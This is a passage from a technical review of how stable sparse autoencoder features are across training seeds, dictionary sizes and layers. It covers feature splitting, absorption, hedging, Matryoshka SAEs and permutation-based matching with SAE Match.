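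Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because another table in the same paper gives different values for the TopK SAE with 64 active latents, with 8.0 per cent unstable and 44.7 per cent stable. The unstable share varies much more between models and layers. Among TopK SAEs, it ran from 0.5 per cent at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 46.8 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, in a dictionary of 65,536 latents. Larger dictionaries were not always less stable. At layer 4 of GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent.

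Very dense SAEs may learn almost no features that reappear with a different seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion training tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active latents and 56 per cent with 128, but near zero with 256. For the densest SAEs, stability stayed near zero at every amount of training tested.

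### What unstable latents do

If unstable latents mattered as much as stable ones, a failed match would mean losing an important label. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off N random stable latents in one condition and 4N random unstable ones in the other. They switched off more unstable latents because these are active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Switching off about 2.4 times as many would have made up for the difference in frequency, so using four times as many made any effect of the unstable latents easier to detect.

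Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing far fewer stable latents clearly reduced it. The team found the same pattern when they put the reconstructions with latents removed back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. However, these results are averages over general text, and a latent for a rare topic can matter a great deal when that topic comes up.

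The labels of stable and unstable latents also differ. Qwen3-32B, a language model, wrote labels such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for unstable latents and "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions" for stable ones. Among labels that scored above 0.7 in detection, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of those for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1 and 32.0 per cent. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents in another 100 with 88 per cent accuracy, using only the label text. A label about spelling therefore suggests that the latent may not reappear with a different seed, though many stable latents have such labels too.

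A good detection score is much weaker evidence that a label will transfer. Stable latents scored higher on average, and 4.5 times as many of them had perfect scores. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still got high scores, while the share of stable latents fell sharply. Paulo and Belrose likewise found accurately labelled latents with no counterpart to transfer the label to, such as one for country names in Supreme Court citations, whose label scored 0.87.

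### The same plane, different latents

One explanation for unstable latents is that the SAE found real structure that can be divided into latents in several equally good ways. For example, part of the activation vector might lie in a plane, like a clock face, with the model using every direction on it. One SAE puts three latents there, pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Adding two neighbouring directions in the right amounts reaches any point on the face, so the SAE reconstructs this part of the vector exactly. With another seed, the three latents might point to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock and reconstruct it equally well.

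Each latent is now 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.5. No pair passes the 0.7 threshold, so a matching method finds no agreement, although the latents of both SAEs lie in the same plane. A label for the 12 o'clock latent describes a range of directions that neither the 10 o'clock nor the 2 o'clock latent covers exactly.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with known true features. The features were 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 free to point anywhere and 20 confined to one plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight of these directions. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 free directions almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. However, the space these latents spanned was clearly more similar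 between runs than expected by chance.

Free rotation inside the plane cannot fully explain that low figure. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows matches between directions up to about 45 degrees apart, so if each run placed 20 latents at random around the plane, nearly every latent would have a match in the other run. Some of the learned directions probably also pointed partly outside the plane, or several were close together.

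The information about the 20 directions was not lost, either. Gerasimov and colleagues took examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's contribution to the reconstruction error, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the SAE's latents were. The method requires the number of directions to be specified in advance. Putting the improved directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction, so the training objective did little to favour them.

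In GPT-2 the shared region has far more than two dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of each group of decoder directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions the group uses. For unstable latents it was 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, or about 450 to 500, and for stable latents it was about 80 per cent. The main directions of this region in one SAE captured the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well as they captured the first SAE's own. This comparison is more informative than the amount captured, because even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59 per cent of a random vector's squared length on average.

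The result makes it plausible that some latents are unstable because different training runs can learn different latents within the same region, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent. In the cases it does explain, a label for the whole region might remain valid after retraining even if the labels for its individual latents cannot.

### How the evaluation text changes the answer

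Unlike the weight comparisons so far, activation measures can vary with the evaluation text. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, changing only the seed, and used optimal transport to compare their activations on stories about animals and stories about families. The average transport cost between two SAEs was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families, a difference of 2.57 per cent. With 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of SAEs differed more on the family stories.

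About 64 per cent of this difference came from the energy weights, because family stories put more energy on latents that match less well. The rest came from changes in co-activation. When every latent had equal weight, the difference was too small to tell from chance. It also failed to generalise, since its confidence intervals all included zero in tests with ten seeds each for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. In GPT-2, at least, this is partly because two opposite changes cancelled out, so individual matches can change even when the total is stable.

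A yes-or-no match would miss a difference between the "mom" and "dad" latents from the previous section. Their transported fractions on family stories are 98.75 per cent one way and 54.76 per cent the other, so the second latent's share of its dictionary's energy is about 1.8 times the first's. The second latent may be active in more contexts or more strongly active in the same ones, and the old label would be too narrow only if it is active in more contexts. Comparing the tokens on which each latent is active would distinguish the two possibilities.

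Suvorikova and colleagues also examined which latents the disagreement came from. For the three larger models, each with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents, they ranked latents by energy and divided them into three groups. The top group had about half of the energy and accounted for 16 to 29 per cent of the transport cost, while the bottom group had 10 per cent of the energy and accounted for 28 to 40 per cent. This fits the GPT-2 result that unstable latents are less active, though the penalty term in the transport plan may exaggerate the effect by pulling mass towards high-energy latents.

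### Is instability a fault to be fixed?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way of dividing up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different seeds lead to different solutions. Song and colleagues accept that SAEs often learn different features from one run to the next, but argue that suitable architectures and settings can greatly reduce the problem. They want researchers to report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error.

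Their main evidence is a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. This score and the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found in the same model measure different things, so the two results need not conflict.

| Study | SAEs | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP, 131,000 latents | 30% | latents passing the encoder and decoder tests |
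| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP, 32,768 latents | 42% | the same |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents | about 75% | latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, averaged over runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, 16,384 latents | 0.80 | average decoder cosine of one-to-one pairs |

Song and colleagues also chose the highest-scoring settings for each architecture, so an ordinary SAE would probably score lower than 0.80. The mean cosine varied widely with how often pairs were active, from 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2 tokens in a million to 0.96 for the most frequent.

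The results support using decoder cosine as a first filter for label transfer. A language model rated the similarity of the two labels in a pair from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and about 2 for pairs with cosines near 0.1, but each average came from only 20 pairs. The group above 0.58 contains 83 per cent of all pairs and mixes moderate matches with nearly perfect ones.

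Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, but the other two teams found the opposite. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average. Researchers can choose whether to count such latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less, to remove those that collapsed during training. Differences in tuning and in which latents are counted may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has yet run an experiment to settle this.

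Song and colleagues also show that two SAEs can disagree even when both have recovered the true features. They generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. Each SAE recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77, because the surplus latents could end up with different directions in each SAE. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery dropped to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Researchers cannot tell which of these cases a language model resembles without knowing how many features it has.

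Several methods try to raise agreement directly. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs in parallel and add a penalty when their directions differ:

(α / number of pairs) × Σ (1 − MMCS), summed over all pairs of SAEs

MMCS is the mean, over the latents of one SAE, of the highest cosine similarity with any latent of the other, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The method, mutual feature regularisation, also restarts SAEs that begin with too many inactive latents. It improved reconstruction loss on GPT-2 small by up to 21.21 per cent. It is based on a test with 512 known features, in which latents shared by two ordinary SAEs tended to be closer to true features, with a correlation of 0.625. But the two SAEs also shared a small cluster of latents that resembled no true feature, so agreement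 is imperfect evidence that a latent matches a true feature, even when the SAEs are independent. When a penalty forces SAEs to agree, their agreement is even weaker evidence that a latent would return in an independent run.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, use a penalty that discourages latents with similar directions inside one SAE from sharing a feature, so that the same latent handles it in every text sample. Suvorikova and colleagues cite this work as training for agreement across seeds, which is a different kind of consistency. Jin, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five seeds and found that absorption and overlap between latents improved each time. This shows that the quality scores are reproducible, but not that the same latents come back.

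A method from Gerasimov and colleagues comes closer to what label reuse requires. They pool the latents of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, fill a new dictionary with the latents that recur most often, and train it briefly. The new SAE had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and about the same explained variance. Its labels scored slightly better (0.85 against 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted intervention. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one. Some latents also became less stable during the final training, so the training objective seems to favour some directions that do not recur.

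Choices of architecture and pooling can remove much of the instability, and Paulo and Belrose's conclusion may understate how much they help. But none of the methods here makes every latent recur, and we can infer little about a particular latent's label from a high average.

### Changing the training text

Training on more text of the same kind helps up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main GPT-2 setting. As the amount increased, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

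Training on a different kind of text is a bigger change than using a different seed, because an SAE can only learn latents for what appears in its training data. In informal tests on GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on different text collections shared far fewer latents than SAEs that differed only in seed. The choice of text may also affect agreement between seeds. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and others reported in 2025 that SAEs agree better when they train on text that the language model generated itself. Cho's team suggests this may be because outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model. Matching studies should therefore state the training text of both SAEs, since a low match rate between two public dictionaries may reflect their data more than their models.

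### Seed disagreement as a reference level

Comparisons of dictionary sizes, layers or models need a seed comparison as a baseline, rather than 100 per cent. If SAEs for two different layers match on 40 per cent of their latents, and two seeds at the same layer match on only 42 per cent under the same rule, the change of layer has had hardly any effect beyond that of changing the seed. The seed comparison needs to use the same type of SAE, number of active latents, amount of training and pairing rule. A figure from another study is not an adequate substitute, because stability varied so much between layers of the same model.

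SAEs with the same starting weights can agree more than SAEs with different ones, so the agreement measured across seeds is not an upper limit. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Features may therefore match better within that collection than they would if the SAEs had been trained independently.

Using several seeds instead of two gives a more precise estimate of how often a latent returns. For a latent that returns in half of runs, the standard error of the estimated return rate is 0.22 with five comparison runs and 0.05 with 95. In the five-seed TinyStories-1M experiment, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much to the standard error as the choice of documents, so extra seeds would have helped more than extra text.

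Return rates for individual latents also make a failed match easier to interpret. If a latent that came back in all 95 runs has no counterpart after a change of layer or model, the change is the likely cause, but the same failure for a latent that came back in only 5 runs is almost no evidence of that. Most public SAEs come without retrained copies, but statistics from a single run can help predict which latents would return. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from one SAE ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone. Researchers could use such a ranking to choose which labels to try to carry over before they train a second SAE.

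## Comparing small and large dictionaries for the same activations

One-to-one matching fails when the dictionaries differ in size, because it leaves the larger dictionary's surplus latents unmatched. Some of these latents may capture information that the smaller SAE lacks, and these need new labels. Others may be pieces of a latent that the smaller SAE already has, and could inherit at least part of its label. A pairing rule alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

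### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare dictionaries of different sizes by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, each on 300 million tokens. Inserting a latent means adding its activation times its decoder direction to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE was missing. If the error rises, the latent overlaps with existing ones, and the reconstruction includes the same information twice.

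Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues use decoder cosine as a shortcut. They call a latent in the larger SAE novel if its highest cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. The threshold comes from the insertion results for GPT-2, where inserting latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and inserting latents above it tended to increase the error. In two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the turning point was about 0.4, so the same cosine can indicate new information in one model and redundant information in another.

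When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43 per cent) were novel. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's mean squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap of 0.59. For the larger SAE, the gap was 0.29. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. The larger SAE's error was 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents alone provide about half of the improvement.

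The other 879 latents each have a close neighbour in a dictionary of only 768, so a one-to-one assignment would leave at least 111 of them without a partner. Leask and colleagues avoid this by linking every pair above the threshold and treating each connected group of latents as a unit. They then replace the small-dictionary latents in a group with the large-dictionary ones. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on accuracy is unclear, because Leask and colleagues report in the main text that swaps improve reconstruction on average, but in an appendix that they generally increase the error.

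Between SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, compared with 57 per cent of the 1,536 latents here. Doubling the dictionary therefore changes far more than retraining does. However, the 57 per cent is a share of the larger dictionary, so it does not measure how many of the old latents remain. If all 768 old latents had remained unchanged and the other 768 had been new, the figure would have been 50 per cent.

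### Latents made of smaller latents

Some groups link one latent in the larger SAE to several in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The second solution is sparser, so the training objective favours it even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

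To test whether large-dictionary latents are combinations, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 decoder directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the labels of a latent's parts, it picked the correct label for that latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

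The parts also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest neighbours from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. A label for a large-dictionary latent may therefore need to draw on several old labels, which a pairing rule that returns a single best match cannot provide.

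### Is there a right dictionary size?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further), and they conclude that no single dictionary size gives such a set. With ordinary training, different seeds produce different dictionaries of the same size, which rules out uniqueness. The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is strong for small ones but weaker for large ones. Reconstruction error was still falling at the largest sizes tested, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, but this doesn't show whether new features would stop appearing in much larger dictionaries. Leask and colleagues studied two models and no very large SAEs.

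The case against atomicity is harder to assess. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. A readable decomposition also doesn't show that the model computes with those parts. GPT-2 could use its Einstein direction as a unit even if that direction is close to a sum of others. If the sparsity objective creates the combinations, a different objective might avoid them at any dictionary size. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and their experiments don't settle the question.

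The paper's advice to choose the dictionary size for the task has better support. In its experiments, classifiers built from a single latent became more accurate with larger dictionaries on some datasets and less accurate on others. Labels written for one dictionary therefore describe the model at one level of detail, and a larger dictionary does not simply add features to the same list.

### Why a threshold loses part of a split

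Suvorikova and colleagues model splitting with a parent latent in one SAE and several children in the other, all with the same decoder direction. Each child has the parent's activation on its own share of the inputs and is inactive elsewhere. Its co-activation with the parent is then the square root of its share of the parent's energy. If two children carry 64 and 36 per cent of the energy, the values are

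ρ(parent, first child) = √0.64 = 0.8

ρ(parent, second child) = √0.36 = 0.6

A co-activation threshold of 0.7 keeps the first child and drops the second, although both decoder cosines are 1. A slightly lower threshold would keep both children in this example, but it would not solve the problem for splits in general. The energy shares add up to 1, so the squared co-activations do too. Two children can therefore both reach 0.7 only if the split is almost exactly even, and three children can never all reach it. With ten equal children, each co-activation is 0.32.

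Optimal transport, which can divide a latent's mass among several partners, sends 64 per cent of the parent's mass to the first child and 36 per cent to the second. The transport costs are 0.4 and 0.8 per unit, for a weighted average of 0.54. The fractions are right, but only because this small problem allows no other plan. In a full dictionary, the children would also receive mass from other latents. Suvorikova and colleagues ran their experiments on SAEs of equal size, so they haven't tested the model on a real split.

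Matching by decoder cosine finds both children if the search runs from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, but it works less well if the children's directions also contain parts that the parent's lacks. Suppose a child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part c times as long. The cosine is then 1/√(1 + c²), which falls below 0.7 once c exceeds about 1.02. Such a child would count as novel under Leask and colleagues' rule, and inserting it could still reduce the error because of the perpendicular part. Some of the 657 novel latents may therefore be narrow versions of old ones, whose labels still partly apply.

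### Absorption in spelling experiments

Each child in a clean split has an obvious boundary, but in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied cases where the boundary is arbitrary. They used the first letters of words because the correct answer is known for every token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B, then found the latent in each Gemma Scope SAE that was most aligned with the probe.

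Some letters showed ordinary splitting. In one SAE at layer 0, one latent was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". A classifier for the letter was clearly better with both latents than with one.

At layer 3, latent 6510 of an SAE with about 16,000 latents seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it activates on, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active there. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

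To see whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and measured the effect of switching off each latent. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S therefore reached the model's answer through latent 1085, the latent for the word itself.

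The team then counted such cases across SAEs. They included a token if the probe identified its first letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent had both a component along the probe direction and a dominant effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. It also occurred in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

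The count is probably too low because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. It is less certain how far the rates apply to topics or grammar, since every word has a first letter and many common words have their own latents.

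### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that a sparsity penalty rewards absorption when one feature always implies another. Let f₁ stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both are present and p₁₀ the probability that only f₁ is. Without absorption, both latents have an activation of 1 on "short", for a total of 2. With full absorption, the "short" latent adds f₁ + f₂ on its own, and the total is 1. For a degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1, the average total activation is

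p₁₁ (2 − δ) + p₁₀

The reconstruction is exact at every δ, so a penalty on total activation pushes δ towards 1.

In this proof, the decoder direction of the "short" latent grows longer as δ increases, but many SAEs fix its length at 1. The latent's activation then has to increase instead, so absorption still reduces the total activation on "short", but by less, from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). TopK SAEs don't penalise total activation, but they limit how many latents can be active, so absorption frees a place for another latent. In a toy model with 12 features, a TopK SAE learned the same pattern.

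Absorption can also be partial. In another toy model, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time. The general latent stayed active when both features were present, but its activation was 0.67 instead of 1.

Absorption is a problem for matching because it barely lowers the similarity scores. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, the general latent loses a share φ of its energy to a more specific latent and otherwise stays the same. The decoder cosine between its old and new versions is 1, and their co-activation is √(1 − φ). If exceptions such as "short" carry 10 per cent of the energy, the co-activation is about 0.95.

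The ideal transport plan sends the fraction φ to the absorbing latent, which reveals the gap. This result holds for four latents considered alone, as the penalty term approaches zero, and assumes that the general and specific activations are proportional wherever they overlap. With the penalties used in practice, a φ of 10 per cent would be hard to notice, because the penalty alone can scatter much more of a latent's mass.

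### How small dictionaries mix features

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. An SAE with too few latents for two correlated features can reduce its error by mixing both into one latent.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent that uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The feature f₁ appears alone 30 per cent of the time and with f₂ 10 per cent of the time. If the latent points exactly along f₁, it reconstructs f₁ perfectly but always misses f₂, for an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction is about 0.96 f₁ + 0.29 f₂, which lowers the error to 0.07 but mixes the two features. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because adding some of f₂ does not make the latent active more often.

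This mixing can happen even when the features do not form a hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together, an SAE with a single latent mixed some of the missing feature into that latent unless the sparsity penalty was strong enough. When they tended to occur apart, the latent took on a negative amount of the missing feature at any penalty. In both cases, an SAE with a latent for each feature learned them correctly. When the features were independent, the single latent contained none of the missing feature, which went into the decoder's constant term instead.

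The team then looked for hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. They gave a copy without the new latents the same additional training. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, the new latents should take over that part, and the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new latents' decoder directions. The team measured this change relative to the copy and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. The result was above zero at every size but much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. Some of this trend may come from the design, since adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50 per cent but one of 65,536 by only 0.1 per cent.

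Hedging can change a latent's direction between dictionary sizes even if the latent has neither split nor lost exceptions. In the single-latent example, the latent's cosine with the clean direction is still 0.96, so the two would still match. If traces of many features were mixed in, the cosine could fall much further. The label would probably be the same in both SAEs, because it describes the main feature, but the smaller SAE's latent would be less reliable for detecting that feature or changing the model's behaviour.

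### What happens to the labels

Suppose a small SAE has a latent labelled "words starting with L", and a larger SAE splits it into two child latents, one for lowercase and one for capital L. The old label is too broad for either child. For example, it wrongly predicts that the capital-letter child will be active on every lowercase L word. The label "words starting with a capital L" is too narrow for the parent because it misses all the lowercase activations. The old label still works as a category if someone adds what distinguishes each child.

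An absorbed latent's label wrongly predicts that the latent will activate on its exceptions. Latent 6510 looks like "starts with S" in any sample of its activations, because "short" never appears among them. The detection test can also miss the error if its non-activating passages are random. A more useful check would be to collect S-words directly and see whether the latent is active on each one.

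The idealised models give different combinations of scores and label errors. Here c is the strength of the general feature relative to the specific one where they overlap.

| Latents compared | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Error in a copied label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and a child with share s of its energy | 1 | √s | too broad for the child, or too narrow for the parent |
| General latent before and after losing share φ | 1 | √(1 − φ) | false on the exceptions |
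| Specific latent before and after absorbing the general feature | 1/√(1 + c²) | 1 | correct about when it is active, but omits part of what it adds |

Co-activation can therefore be low when a label needs only a small correction and high when the label has permanent exceptions. Decoder cosine has the same weakness, since it equals 1 in both of the first two rows.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to provide both broad and narrow latents in one dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give a motivating example from a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent SAE was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. Its counterpart in a 1,000-latent SAE was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent.

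A Matryoshka SAE has several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, and for each size m it must reconstruct the activation vector from its first m latents alone. Training minimises

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the sizes m

plus a term that discourages permanently inactive latents. Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the female-words latent is among the first 300 and the "Lily" latent comes later, the reconstruction from 300 latents has nothing else to use for "Lily". Turning off the general latent on that name would increase the error at that size, so absorption no longer pays.

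On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues found that the nested SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and less overlap between decoder directions. The nested SAEs were also better at classifying concepts from a few latents and at removing one concept without disturbing others. Their performance often improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse. But they left slightly more of the variation in the activation vectors unexplained and took modestly longer to train.

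Nesting also brings back hedging, because the inner levels are small dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on their own. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They propose adjusting each level's weight in the training loss, which reduces the combined harm from the two problems but eliminates neither.

The main advantage of a nested SAE for labelling is that its latents need no matching across dictionary sizes. The encoder computes each activation once, regardless of how many later latents the reconstruction uses, so latent 200 has the same activation, direction and label in the 300-latent version as in the full dictionary. A user could label the core latents first and later ones as needed.

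That guarantee covers only one trained SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not ensure that the same useful features return across training runs or sparsity levels, though nesting may make this more likely. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Wang and others reported in 2025 that ordering the latents in a similar way improved consistency.

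Anyone who wants a fixed core therefore has to choose the largest size before training. A possible alternative is to add latents to a finished SAE and continue training it. The hedging experiment did this with ordinary SAEs, and the old latents' directions moved, so their labels would need checking again even though their index numbers stayed the same.

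## Following features from layer to layer

Decoder cosine can match latents across layers only if feature directions stay roughly fixed from one layer to the next. The residual stream gives some reason to expect this, at least between nearby layers.

### Why nearby layers share directions

Let x_l be the residual stream vector that enters layer l, and let u_l be the layer's combined attention and MLP output. Then

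x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. If x_l contains three units of some direction d, x_{l+1} contains them too, unless the update adds or removes some of d. SAEs at both layers can then reduce their error by learning a latent with direction d.

The update also depends on x_l, so changing the amount of d in the vector can change what the layer adds. *ROCKET* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives a bound on this effect. Suppose a small change in the vector alters each layer's update by at most ε times the size of the change. After n layers, the resulting change differs from the original one by at most a fraction

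exp(nε) − 1

With ε = 0.05, that is 5 per cent after one layer, so the direction has hardly turned. After 13 layers it is 92 per cent, which would allow the cosine between the old and new directions to fall to 0.40. This is a worst case, and the true ε of a language model may differ from 0.05, but the guarantee weakens with distance. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) finds a similar pattern in measurements. It fits linear maps that predict a later residual vector from an earlier one and tests them on SAE latents. The maps get worse with depth and with the number of layers skipped.

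The argument is much weaker for SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The residual stream carries each MLP's output forward, but the next MLP's output is a new vector that does not include it. A shared direction could mean the same thing in both outputs, since both are added to the same stream, but there is little benefit in the second MLP writing a feature that is already there. A latent for the MLP at layer 12 may therefore have no counterpart at layer 13, even if the latent's direction is still in the stream.

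### SAE Match

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) assume that two layers have largely the same latents in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, reorders one SAE's latents to make the two SAEs' weights as similar as possible, without using any text.

The first step, parameter folding, moves each latent's JumpReLU threshold into its weights. For latent i with encoder row w_i, encoder bias b_i, decoder direction d_i and threshold θ_i, the folded values are

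w_i′ = w_i / θ_i,  b_i′ = b_i / θ_i,  d_i′ = θ_i d_i,  θ_i′ = 1

Folding divides the activation by θ_i and multiplies the decoder vector by θ_i, so the reconstruction stays the same. Folding matters because residual vectors grow longer with depth, and Balagansky and colleagues found that the thresholds grow with them. The decoder vectors all have similar lengths before folding, so they reflect this growth only afterwards.

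The second step finds the permutation P, which pairs each latent i in layer A with a latent P(i) in layer B, that has the smallest total squared error. For the decoder weights, the total is

Σ ‖θ_i d_i − θ_P(i) d_P(i)‖²

If the original directions have length 1, expanding the square gives θ_i² + θ_P(i)² − 2 θ_i θ_P(i) cos(d_i, d_P(i)) for each pair. Every latent appears exactly once, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total for every permutation. The best permutation is therefore the one that maximises

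Σ θ_i θ_P(i) cos(d_i, d_P(i))

This is the one-to-one assignment on decoder cosines from earlier, except that latents with high thresholds get more weight. If all latents in a layer had the same threshold, folding would not change the permutation. That may explain why folding had almost no effect on the permutation when Laptev and colleagues tested it on layers 14 and 15, unless they included the encoder biases. Folding did help when they used the permutation to pass activations from one layer's SAE to the other's, where the difference in scale matters directly. The full version of SAE Match adds the errors for the encoder weights and biases. Matching on the decoder alone worked about as well, but matching on the encoder alone worked poorly.

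To match distant layers, SAE Match can chain permutations:

P(A→C) ≈ P(B→C) P(A→B)

If latent 40 at layer 12 matches latent 7 at layer 13, and latent 7 matches latent 310 at layer 14, chaining the two matches links latent 40 to latent 310. Each link compares neighbouring layers, where directions are most comparable, but one wrong link usually makes the rest of the chain wrong. If each link were right 90 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all the links in a chain of 13 would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

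Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. Pairing latents by index gave a large error, so starting the SAEs from the same seed did not keep their latents in the same order across layers. GPT-4o mini then compared the Neuronpedia labels in each matched pair and rated their meanings as the same, possibly the same, or different. Before about layer 10, it rated almost no pairs as the same. For latents starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, the labels became less similar with each layer but stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. Chained matches worked about as well as direct ones over short distances, especially in the later layers, but worse over longer distances.

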